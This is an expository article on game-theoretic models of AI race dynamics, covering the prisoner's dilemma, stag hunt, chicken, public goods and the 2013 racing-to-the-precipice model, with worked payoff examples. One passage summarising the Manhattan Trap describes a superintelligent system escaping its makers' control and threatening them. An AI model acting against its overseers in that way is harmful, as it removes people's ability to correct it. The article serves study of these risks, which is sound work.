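# Group Decision Making and Coordination Problems in Reducing Risk from Advanced AI

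## What a coordination problem is and why it bears on existential risk

A coordination problem arises when people or groups who choose separately reach an outcome that is worse for all of them than one they could have reached by choosing together. Economists and political scientists have long studied such problems in overfishing, arms races and vaccination campaigns. With advanced AI, the choices are made by companies, governments and researchers, and the bad outcome may be an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential.

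Suppose two frontier developers, companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time, each have a new model ready. Each company's safety team wants three more months for tests. Both boards would rather have both models tested than neither, since a serious accident with either would hurt the whole industry and perhaps much else. But a company that waits alone loses customers to the other. Suppose the boards count everything in losses. If both companies test, each loses 1 from the delay. If both ship immediately, each loses 2 from the higher risk of an accident. If only one ships immediately, it loses 0 because its new customers make up for its share of the risk, while the company that waits loses 3.

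If its rival tests, a company loses 0 by shipping and 1 by testing. If its rival ships, it loses 2 by shipping and 3 by testing. Shipping is therefore a dominant strategy, a choice that is best for an actor whatever the others do. Both companies ship, and the result is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one for each actor, in which no actor can gain by changing only its own. If both had tested, each would have lost 1 instead of 2. Switching to that outcome would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off, but neither company can bring it about alone.

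The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) notes that each player needs to know only its own payoffs to conclude that it should defect. A player can therefore reach that conclusion without malice or even mistrust.

### Four games, told apart by their payoffs

The two developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, though all would do better if all cooperated than if all defected. Their payoffs come from *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020), a research agenda of the Center on Long-Term Risk. Game theorists label the four possible payoffs with letters: R (reward) when both cooperate, P (punishment) when both defect, T (temptation) for defecting alone and S (sucker) for cooperating alone. Clifton also uses two differences between these payoffs: "greed"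 (T − R), which is what a player gains by defecting when the other cooperates, and "fear" (P − S), which is what it avoids losing by defecting when the other defects.

| Game | Order of payoffs | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) | Equilibria without randomising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | positive | positive | both defect |
| Stag hunt | R > T and P, both > S | negative | positive | both cooperate, or both defect |
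| Chicken | T > R > S > P | positive | negative | one defects, the other cooperates |
| Public good (many players) | defecting always pays more than cooperating; all cooperating beats all defecting | positive | positive | all defect |

In a stag hunt, also called an assurance game, each player does best by cooperating if the others cooperate and by defecting if they don't, so the choice depends on how sure a player is of the others. In the Stanford entry's example, two hunters get 4 each if they hunt a stag together. A hunter who goes after a hare gets 3 for certain, and one who hunts the stag alone gets nothing. If a hunter thinks there is a probability *q* that his partner will hunt the stag, he expects 4*q* from hunting it too, so he should do so only if *q* is above three quarters. Two developers with payoffs like these could both be willing to test their systems and still ship without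 testing, because neither was 75 per cent sure that the other would test.

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head toward each other. Each most wants to hold course while the other swerves, but if neither swerves they crash, which is the worst result for both. In Clifton's version, a crash has a payoff of −10 for each driver, and a driver who swerves alone gets −1. If neither knows what the other will do, in equilibrium each holds course one time in ten, so they crash about one time in a hundred. That would be a large risk if the result were a catastrophe instead of a crash.

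A public goods game extends the prisoner's dilemma to larger groups. Suppose ten companies each have one unit of money they could put into shared safety research, and each unit contributed produces three units of benefit, split equally among all ten. A company gets back only 0.3 units from its own contribution, so it loses 0.7 by contributing, whatever the others do. Yet each company ends up with 3 units if all contribute and only 1 if none do. In a report on existential risks, the Future of Humanity Institute (2017), then a research centre at Oxford, applied this reasoning to countries, arguing that each tends to spend too little on reducing the risk of disaster because the benefits go to every country. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of dangers from AI, adds that each country gains when others restrict dangerous capabilities but would like to keep developing its own.

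*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of AI safety scenarios written as games, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas, brinkmanship as chicken, and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. Researchers disagree, however, about which game AI developers are in.

### From coordination failure to existential risk

The argument that connects these games with existential risk has four premises and a conclusion.

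1. Some technology can cause harm that nobody can reverse, and advanced AI may be such a technology.
2. Caution (more tests, a delay, a decision not to release) is costly to whoever exercises it.
3. The harm falls on everyone, the cautious included.
4. No authority can impose caution on all the actors.
5. So the actors together take too little caution.

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is the best-known defence of premise 1. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, he imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. In fact a bomb needs kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, but nobody knew that before doing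 the physics. Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the urn holds no black ball. He also sets the bar for "devastation" below extinction, at the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Accepting his whole argument therefore does not by itself establish an existential risk. The economist Robin Hanson is among those who doubt the premise. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), he was sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too much on governance.

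The ordinary economics of product safety provides an objection to premise 2. Companies that sell dangerous products lose customers, reputation and lawsuits, so caution may largely pay for itself. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) sets out this case and its limits. Buyers cannot judge how safe a complex model is, and often the developer cannot either. Waiting to see what goes wrong is a poor policy when the first failure may be irreversible. Many of the victims would be people who never bought the product, and no company can pay out more than it has, so companies have too little financial reason to prevent the very worst outcomes. The paper argues that even where markets, courts and regulators reward safety, a company with close competitors will invest less in it than one that is sure of being first. The objection is therefore strong for defects that customers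 notice and can survive, but weak for the catastrophes that the argument is about.

Writers who see AI mainly as a contest between states challenge premise 3, because they think much of the harm lies in losing, which hurts only one side. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the finance scholar David Tan (2025) gives Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 work as an example, reading it as presenting rigorous safety testing as a burden the United States cannot accept while competing with China. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on coordination failures in labour markets and AI, describes the psychology behind this reasoning. Actors see falling behind as certain and immediate but a shared disaster as only probable and distant, so a risk-averse actor speeds up.

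Bostrom calls the situation in premise 4 the "semi-anarchic default condition". Under this condition, states cannot reliably stop every small group on their territory, no dependable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, and among the very many actors some will always pursue their own interest and a few would destroy civilisation even if it badly harmed them. People who put their hopes in law deny the premise at least in part. Tan, for instance, proposes to make developers liable for unsafe deployment and to have the winner share its prize, and both remedies presuppose somebody who can enforce them. Others deny that restraint has to be imposed by an authority. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, report a further complaint from the current debate, that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of incumbent firms. This complaint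 is compatible with premise 4, since it concerns whether such an authority would be welcome rather than whether one exists.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion needs something more, namely an assumption about sizes. Let a developer gain *b* by skipping a precaution, let skipping raise the probability of catastrophe by *p*, and let the catastrophe cost each of *n* parties, the developer among them, an amount *L*. The developer skips the precaution if *b* > *pL*. For the group as a whole, skipping is worthwhile only if *b* > *npL*. Too little caution results when the gain lies between the two:

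*pL* < *b* < *npL*

Below this range, self-interest is enough to keep the developer careful, and above it the precaution is not worth taking even for the group. With two players, the upper limit is twice the lower one, which agrees with Tan's observation that in a two-player race the true social loss from ruin is double what each player counts. If *n* includes all of humanity, the range is enormous. Under Premise 3, therefore, a shared catastrophe gives every developer a private reason for care, but that reason is far weaker than the public one.

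Many of the differences between recent models can be read as different assumptions about *p*. The economists Fudenberg and Koh model two profit-maximising firms facing a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. There is no regulator, and the leading firm can lower the danger by pausing. When the danger is low, the firms race, which means they develop capabilities as fast as possible and safety suffers. When the danger is intermediate, racing and pacing are both equilibria, where pacing means developing capabilities only as fast as safety work can keep up. When the danger is high, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing is not. Tan starts with a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will deploy. Waiting then does almost nothing to prevent the catastrophe, so *p* is close to zero and the size of *L* no longer matters. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*,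 too, universal acceleration is the only equilibrium. The premises therefore imply "too little caution" only under some payoffs, and anyone who relies on that inference has to show that the AI industry has those payoffs.

### Incentives, estimates and values

So far the two developers have failed because of their incentives. Even if they agreed on every fact, each could still release early for its own financial benefit. But they could also release early for other reasons.

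Suppose that the owners of both companies care only about the public good. One safety team puts the chance of a serious accident at one in a thousand, the other at one in twenty, and the company with the lower estimate releases its system. The companies have no conflict of interest, and if they had compared their evidence, they might have agreed on one estimate and one decision. Yang and Sandberg (2023), in *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, argue that people who work on catastrophic risk tend to frame group failures too narrowly, as games like the prisoner's dilemma. They point out that a group also has to process information scattered among its members, and can do this well or badly whatever its incentives. In an example from Bostrom's story of easy nuclear weapons, a government bans the dangerous research, and one person who opposes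 the ban publishes the secret, believing that the benefits outweigh the risks.

Finally, suppose the companies are equally public-spirited and agree in their estimate of the risk, say one in a hundred. One gives most weight to patients whom the new model might help this year, and the other to future generations, who would lose everything in a catastrophe and have no say in the decision. More data will not resolve their disagreement, because they differ in values. They need a procedure for deciding, such as a vote or a bargain, and Arrow's theorem limits what any voting rule can guarantee.

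The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A large fine for early release would solve the first case by making early release unprofitable. The same fine might lead a sincere optimist to delay a release that really was safe, and it would not help determine which estimate was right. Actual cases are mixed. A company that stands to profit from a release will find it easier to believe that the release is safe, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a developer that plays down a risk believes the risk is small.

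### How the research area developed

The prisoner's dilemma dates from early 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with military clients, had two colleagues play it a hundred times. The mathematician Albert Tucker came up with the story about prisoners to explain the game to psychologists. Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) applied similar reasoning to nuclear strategy. Schelling stressed that enemies in a nuclear standoff share an interest in avoiding war, so threats, promises and tacit understandings matter as much as force. Fudenberg and Koh cite him for the idea that rivalry can produce mutual restraint.

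Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a large group with a common interest will usually fail to act on it unless somebody coerces or separately rewards its members, while a small group may manage without this. Three years later, the biologist Garrett Hardin described herdsmen who ruin a shared pasture because each gets all the income from an extra cow but bears only a fraction of the damage. Elinor Ostrom challenged this pessimism with field evidence in *Governing the Commons* (1990). She described Swiss villages and Spanish farmers who had maintained shared alpine pastures and irrigation canals for centuries under rules they wrote and enforced themselves. Her cases are the main empirical reason to doubt premise 4. However, the villagers could watch one another and learn from small mistakes, and developers of a technology that might cause one irreversible disaster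 may have neither advantage.

AI researchers took up these ideas in earnest only in the late 2010s. In 2018 the political scientist Allan Dafoe published *AI Governance*, a research agenda for the Future of Humanity Institute on the norms, policies and institutions needed for advanced AI to turn out well. Its three parts covered what is technically possible, how firms, governments and publics contend with one another, and what an ideal system of governance would look like. Clifton's agenda, which followed in January 2020, focused mainly on conflict between powerful AI systems, or between people who act with their help. Clifton borrowed from the study of war the question of why rational parties fight when a settlement would leave both better off.

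In December of the same year, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), most of them at the AI company DeepMind, proposed a more constructive programme in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. They wanted to build machines that cooperate well and tools that help people cooperate. They named four capabilities this requires: understanding the other parties, communicating with them, making commitments that others can believe, and setting up institutions. They also warned that skill in cooperation can be used to exclude outsiders and is closely related to skill in coercion. By September 2026, when the heads of several leading AI companies came out in favour of pacing AI development, Fudenberg and Koh could ask an old question about the AI industry in particular, namely when self-interested firms will slow down to a safe speed without a government making them.

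## Which game AI developers are in

Whether self-interested developers will slow down, and what would help if they don't, depends on the game they are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, reassurance doesn't help, so someone has to change the payoffs, for instance with fines, or enforce an agreement. In a stag hunt, developers need only the assurance that the others will slow down too, which inspections might provide. In chicken, the developer that commits first has the advantage. If it visibly commits to going ahead, for example by signing contracts for computing power that it cannot cancel, its rival has to either give way or accept the worst outcome for both.

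### A worked example

Two developers, A and B, each choose between being careful and racing. The first number in each cell is A's payoff, the second B's.

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Racing is dominant for both, and each ends up with 2 when it could have had 4, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose that a developer racing alone has a chance *d* of causing a disaster that leaves both with 0. Racing alone then pays 5(1 − *d*) on average, and caution is the better reply to a careful rival if

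4 > 5(1 − *d*), which means *d* > 0.2.

Above 0.2, caution is the best response to caution, but racing is still the best response to racing. The game has therefore become a stag hunt without any government action.

Take *d* = 0.4, so that racing alone pays 3, and leave the other payoffs unchanged. If A believes with probability *q* that B will be careful, A expects 4*q* from caution and 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) from racing. Caution is at least as good if

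4*q* ≥ 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), which means *q* ≥ 2/3.

In general, the trust A needs is 2/(1 + 5*d*), which is complete certainty at *d* = 0.2, two thirds at 0.4 and one half at 0.6. These figures are based on a fixed payoff of 2 from mutual racing. If mutual racing carried the same chance of disaster, its payoff would fall to 1.2 at *d* = 0.4, and A would need to be only about 55 per cent sure of B. Two companies with the same commercial prospects may therefore choose differently just because they differ in their estimates of *d* or in their trust in each other.

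### Safety as a collective action problem

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that AI companies face a collective action problem over safety. They use this term for a coordination problem in which each company thinks it should defect, given what it expects the others to do. This can be a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt in which the players distrust each other. They define cooperation as maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety, and companies that do this can still compete in everything else.

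When one company cuts its safety work to go faster, its expected place in the race improves and the others' places worsen, so they have a reason to cut theirs too. The cuts can continue until winning is barely worth the trouble. The companies may then be in much the same order as before, but with more dangerous systems.

Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, but they do not usually race to the bottom on safety. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield thought this was most likely because regulators, courts and customers have made safety failures expensive. They doubted that these forces were strong enough in AI. Besides the weaknesses of markets and liability described earlier, they noted that regulators who cannot measure a system's risk may be too strict or too lax, and that companies can move to another country. If progress came in a sudden leap, a company might also gain an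 enormous advantage before customers or courts could react. The European Union has since passed its AI Act, so the legal gap has narrowed since 2019, but a law does not by itself make risk easier to measure.

The argument assumes at least a moderate advantage in being first, which the paper acknowledges may be false. Companies that enter a market late can use the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and they often do better. If the same is true of AI, developers have much less reason to race.

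The paper lists five factors that favour cooperation, each corresponding to a term in the calculation above. The right-hand column shows how they apply to the stag hunt in which racing alone has a payoff of 3.

| Factor | Meaning | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each is more confident that the other will cooperate | *q* rises towards 2/3 |
| Shared upside | Mutual caution pays more | 4 becomes 5; trust needed falls to 1/2 |
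| Low exposure | Being careful alone costs less | 0 becomes 1; trust needed falls to 1/2 |
| Low advantage | Racing alone pays less | 3 becomes 2; trust needed falls to 1/2 |
| Shared downside | Mutual racing pays less | 2 becomes 1; trust needed falls to 1/2 |

Fines and liability work by changing the last two factors. Customers who pay more for safe products increase shared upside and reduce a careful company's exposure. Trust and payoffs also affect each other. When a company sees its rival's incentives improve, it has more reason to trust that rival. In the same way, a loss of trust can lead to further loss of trust.

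In the original prisoner's dilemma, where racing alone has a payoff of 5, only a higher payoff for mutual caution or a lower one for racing alone can remove the temptation to race against a careful rival. Trust alone achieves nothing, and lower exposure and a worse shared downside leave that temptation in place.

AI developers may also be in several games at once. In a review summarised in *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville, 2021), de Neufville and Seth Baum distinguished tasks such as building common AI platforms, where private and collective interests mostly coincide, from races, where those interests diverge. They argued that regulation, markets and self-organisation can each solve some of these problems, but none can solve them all.

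### How much danger developers see

One objection to the stag hunt diagnosis is that developers do not believe *d* is high. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) shows that this belief can determine which game the players are in. It models two countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Speeding up improves a country's chance of being first but harms both countries. Suppose that speeding up while the other country does not raises that chance from 50 to 70 per cent. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma if a fifth of the gap between first and second prize exceeds the harm to each country, and a coordination game if it does not. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise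 concludes that adding cumulative existential and systemic risks to such a race could create conditions for cooperation.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, collects statements by the heads of AI companies about the danger from AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have put the probability of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more. Sam Altman of OpenAI has called it "not zero", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called it "definitely non-zero" and probably not negligible.

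In the worked example, a 10 per cent chance of disaster is too low to make the game a stag hunt, but a developer's payoff in a disaster is 0, the same as for losing the race. The LessWrong post treats catastrophe as a separate and worse outcome. If winning is a gain of *W* and catastrophe a loss of *D*, both measured against a world in which nobody builds, racing alone has a negative expected value once the probability of catastrophe exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). That threshold is 10 per cent if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. A company head who puts the chance of human extinction at 10 per cent will find it hard to maintain that the game is a prisoner's dilemma, unless he values winning extraordinarily highly. Some may value it that much. A commenter on the post observed that a person who expects AI to save him from dying of old age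 has much to gain from speed.

These statements are still weak evidence, because the percentages refer to catastrophe in general, whereas *d* is the danger that one developer creates by racing while the others are careful. Several company heads called for pacing in September 2026, but their calls do not settle which game developers are in, because players in a prisoner's dilemma also want everyone to slow down.

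Governments' views are even harder to determine. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that states increasingly fear losing control of AI, citing President Biden's executive order of October 2023, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley summit the following month, and the AI safety institutes founded since. But a government could found a testing institute while believing that the risk is 1 per cent, and the White House's action plan of July 2025 stressed American leadership. Xi Jinping has mentioned the risk of losing control in a speech, though the LessWrong post says this is hard to interpret.

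### Whether "arms race" fits the payoffs

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts thinks people have borrowed the term "arms race" without checking the payoffs. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) compares three games. In the arms race, a side loses 1 unit by building weapons, and a side that builds more than the other takes all 10 of its units. Each side therefore does better by building, whatever the other does. In the "suicide race", any building destroys everything, so the existence of a rival is no reason to build. In the third game, building causes destruction half the time and otherwise leads to the ordinary arms race. If neither side builds, each gets 0. On average, a side that builds alone gets −1, each side gets −6 if both build, and a side that holds back alone gets −10, so each side should copy the other.

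This game is a stag hunt, but on Grace's numbers a side should hold back only if it is at least 80 per cent sure that its rival will too. If the chance of destruction is below 45 per cent, the game reverts to a prisoner's dilemma. These thresholds are so high because the game treats extinction as no worse for a side than defeat. Grace says that she made the parameters up, and she claims only that it is far from obvious that AI developers are in an arms race.

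*The Manhattan Trap* makes a bolder claim about states. Those who want the United States to race for superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human performance at almost every mental task, assume that the first state to build it will gain a decisive military advantage. They also assume that states are rational and know this. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and derive three dangers from them:

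- **War.** A nuclear power that expects to lose its deterrent has reason to attack its rival's data centres and chip factories before the project is complete. If its spies can steal the research, it may keep pace instead, but then the leader loses its lead.
- **Loss of control.** A system able to defeat the world's armed forces would be a mortal threat to its own makers if they lost control of it. Only very rapid progress would give one state such a lead, and rapid progress leaves little time to develop controls.
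- **Concentration of power.** The few people in charge of the system could also overpower the rest of their own country, so an American victory might end American democracy.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly argues that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a "trust dilemma", their name for a stag hunt. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone and 0 if it holds back alone. (Their printed table matches their text only if the first number in each cell is the column player's payoff.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is above 11 per cent. Grace's payoffs put that threshold at 80 per cent. Both sets of payoffs are invented, so agreeing that the game is a stag hunt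 doesn't settle how hard cooperation would be.

The argument also has a gap. How tempted a state is to build depends on how dangerous building is when its rival holds back, and part of the danger Katzke and Futerman describe comes from haste. A state without a competitor could take its time working out how to control the AI. It would still face a possible attack and the concentration of power at home. Those risks may be enough to deter it, but this case against building alone is weaker than the case against a two-sided race.

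Governments also may not accept the assumptions. In 2024 a commission advising the US Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. But according to Katzke and Futerman, the dominant view in American politics at the time was only that the country should keep a general technological lead. The trap they describe does not apply to a government with that view, but such a government also lacks the usual reason for an all-out race.

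### The rival who presses ahead

The most common reply to any proposal for restraint is that somebody else will carry on. Aschenbrenner, in a passage quoted in the LessWrong post, argued that arms control for superintelligence would be extremely unstable because each side could easily break out of it. Roussel and colleagues give a more recent example. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, answered a call to ban superintelligence by pointing to the head of China's Alibaba, who had announced a roadmap towards it and more than $53 billion of investment.

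This is sound advice for a developer whose rival is certain to race, but it does not show which game they are in, because racing is the best reply to racing in both a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma. To show that they are in a prisoner's dilemma, one would have to show that the rival would race even if it were confident that the developer would not. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, makes the related point that people may be building AI fast even if speed is not in their interest, so the fact that many are doing it does not show that it is. In 2022 she also noted that if fear of China is the only thing keeping the United States from slowing down, China is well placed to propose that both countries slow down.

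Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a country's belief about its rival affects its decision to build superintelligence. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20 per cent chance China will build it if the United States does not. If the United States considers these outcomes equally bad, it will build. If inspections lowered its estimate of the chance that China will build to 5 per cent, it would not.

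The LessWrong post also quotes the writer Hunter Ash, who thinks inspections would not be enough. He argues that a country can keep nuclear weapons in reserve to deter an attack, but whoever first switches on a superintelligence that works as intended has already won. He infers that restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50 per cent. The post replies that the harm of losing does not affect whether the game is a stag hunt. This is correct, because the harm of losing does not enter the comparison between racing alone and mutual restraint. But it does affect how much a player needs to trust its rival. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent and catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a player needs to be 44 per cent sure that its rival will hold back. If losing is three times as bad, it needs to be 62 per cent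 sure. Ash's fear is therefore a reason to demand better verification, but it does not show that the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

The argument about rivals is stronger when the two sides are unequal. In one outcome of the model by Roussel and colleagues, the leading state pauses because it fears catastrophe, and the lagging state uses the pause to overtake it. Reassuring the lagging state would not help, because it already knows that the leader will be careful and races for that reason. It would stop only if its payoffs or its view of the danger changed.

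Racing may be a mistake even against an opponent determined to race. Grace built a spreadsheet model in which unsafe AGI has a 7 per cent chance of causing doom and the opponent spends nothing on safety. Investing fully in safety reduces a player's chance of being first from 50 per cent to zero, but half of the safety benefit carries over to the opponent's system. With her other settings, the player's best choice is still to invest everything in safety. This result depends heavily on the carry-over, and would not hold if the opponent ignored the player's safety research.

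### The structural account

Ali Dasdan's *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper from December 2025, takes the most pessimistic view. It defines a "structural tragedy" by five conditions: there are several independent actors, their choices harm others, each does better by defecting whatever the others do, everyone would be better off if all cooperated, and agreements are hard to enforce. Dasdan finds all five in AI development. He then compares AI with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons on eight points, including verification, the cost of entry and the difficulty of separating military from civilian uses, and concludes that AI is harder to coordinate. He cites as evidence the drone war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years despite international talks on governing such weapons.

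The third condition assumes the point in dispute. If *d* is above 0.2 in the worked example, defecting is no longer always the better choice, and the tragedy is not inevitable. Drones are a poor test of this, because a side that builds more of them does not risk destroying itself. Dasdan also starts from the puzzle that leading researchers warn of existential risk while development accelerates, but the same thing would happen in a stag hunt in which every developer expects the others to race.

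His first condition is harder to dismiss, because the worked example has only one rival. Suppose that a single racer is enough to spoil the benefits of caution, and that each rival will independently be careful with probability 0.9. With one rival, that probability is well above the two-thirds threshold, but with four, the chance that all of them will be careful is 66 per cent, just below the threshold, so the developer should race.

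## How competition lowers safety in one-shot race models

In the games described so far, a developer either takes care or races. In practice, developers can be more or less careful, and how many precautions they drop may depend on how close their rivals are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) therefore models safety as a matter of degree. Economists had modelled patent races since the 1970s, according to the literature survey in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), but in this AI race the winner's invention may ruin everyone.

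Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's level of safety.

A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* stands for enmity, the team's loss when a rival wins safely rather than the team itself. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's safe success is as bad for it as a disaster. The model leaves out enmity above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's safe success.

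### How far the leader cuts safety

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can overtake it only by choosing a level just below *s* − *D*. Its AI would then work with probability *s* − *D*, which is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*. The laggard is indifferent when

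*s* − *D* = (1 − *e*)*s*, which means *s* = *D*/*e*.

The leader chooses a safety level *s* of exactly *D*/*e*, or complete safety if its lead *D* is greater than *e*, which is the formula Armstrong and colleagues give. If the leader were any safer, the laggard would gain by overtaking it, and if it were less safe, it would be taking risks for nothing. The laggard stays just behind, at *s* − *D*, so the leader cannot add precautions without losing.

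With a lead of 0.2, the results are as follows.

| | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's safety | 40% | 20% |
| Laggard's safety | 20% | 0% |
| Chance of disaster | 60% | 80% |
| Leader's payoff (if both were completely safe) | 0.4 (1) | 0.2 (1) |
| Laggard's payoff (if both were completely safe) | 0.2 (0.5) | 0 (0) |

The leader wins in every case, so cutting safety does not change who wins. At *e* = 0.5, both teams would be better off if both took every precaution. At *e* = 1, the laggard gets nothing either way, so it has no reason to agree to a safety standard. The laggard is also less careful than the leader, and *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar tendency among people playing a race game in a laboratory.

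Lower enmity always makes the race safer in this model, and Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman suggest building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects to reduce it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to study a promise by developers to share extremely large profits. If the winner in the example with *e* = 0.5 has to give a tenth of its prize to the loser, the laggard's expected payoff is 0.9(*s* − 0.2) from overtaking and 0.6*s* from letting the leader win. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of 60 per cent instead of 40 without giving the laggard a reason to overtake.

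### Why knowing more can be dangerous

The most surprising result of the 2013 paper concerns information. In its model, each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum *μ*. A team can add at most 1 to its score by dropping precautions, so skill usually decides the race when *μ* is high, and risk-taking decides it when *μ* is low. The paper compares three states of knowledge.

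If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all *n* teams choose the same safety level. A small cut *ε* in safety raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *es*. But in the one case in *n* where the team would have won anyway, the cut makes its AI less safe, which lowers the team's expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(1 + *e*(*n* − 1)), so weaker teams take more risk. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the winner's safety is *D*/*e*, where *D* is its capability lead over the second team. In all three cases, safety cannot exceed 1.

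The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity | *μ* | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

Suppose *e* = 1, *μ* = 2, and the two teams' capabilities are 1.8 and 1.6. Teams that know neither capability take every precaution, because cutting safety is as likely to spoil a race they were winning as to rescue one they were losing. A team that knows only its own capability of 1.8 is confident of winning and chooses 90 per cent safety. Once it learns that its rival has 1.6, it cuts its safety to 20 per cent. Information can also raise safety, because if the rival had only 0.3, the leader would learn that it was far ahead and would take every precaution.

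When *μ* is high, the bad surprise of learning that a rival is close matters more. If capabilities are public, the danger comes from two teams being close together, and the probability of that falls in proportion to 1/*μ*. If capabilities are private, the winner takes large risks only if it is weak. That requires all *n* teams to be weak, which has a probability that falls in proportion to 1/*μ*ⁿ.

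In the original model, complete ignorance is always at least as safe as private or public information. But as Armstrong and colleagues point out, public information is safer than private when enmity and *μ* are both low, as in the fourth row of the table. At *e* = 0.5, public information becomes the more dangerous of the two only when *μ* exceeds about 1.7. The often-repeated summary that information increases danger is therefore too simple even for this model. Complete ignorance is also not a policy anyone can choose. The 2013 paper considered it close to the state of AI research at the time, when teams knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. Developers now have a good idea of how performance grows with computing power, so they know more about their own position.

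Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster. At *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, going from two teams to five raises it from 0 to 60 per cent if teams have no information about capabilities, and from 42 to 67 per cent if they have full information. The exception is private information with a high *μ*. At *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 6, the same change lowers the risk from about 2 per cent to half a per cent, because the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak. A higher *μ* lowers the risk in every case. The technology largely determines *μ*, but funders could raise it by favouring lines of research in which skipping precautions saves little time.

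### Luck in the race

The 2013 model assumes that the highest score wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced this with a lottery that favours the team with the higher score. In their model of two states, a state whose score is ahead by *g* wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−*mg*)),

where *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 per cent chance of winning at *m* = 1 and an 88 per cent chance at *m* = 10. As *m* grows without limit, the states' choices approach those of the 2013 model, including the leader's safety of *D*/*e*.

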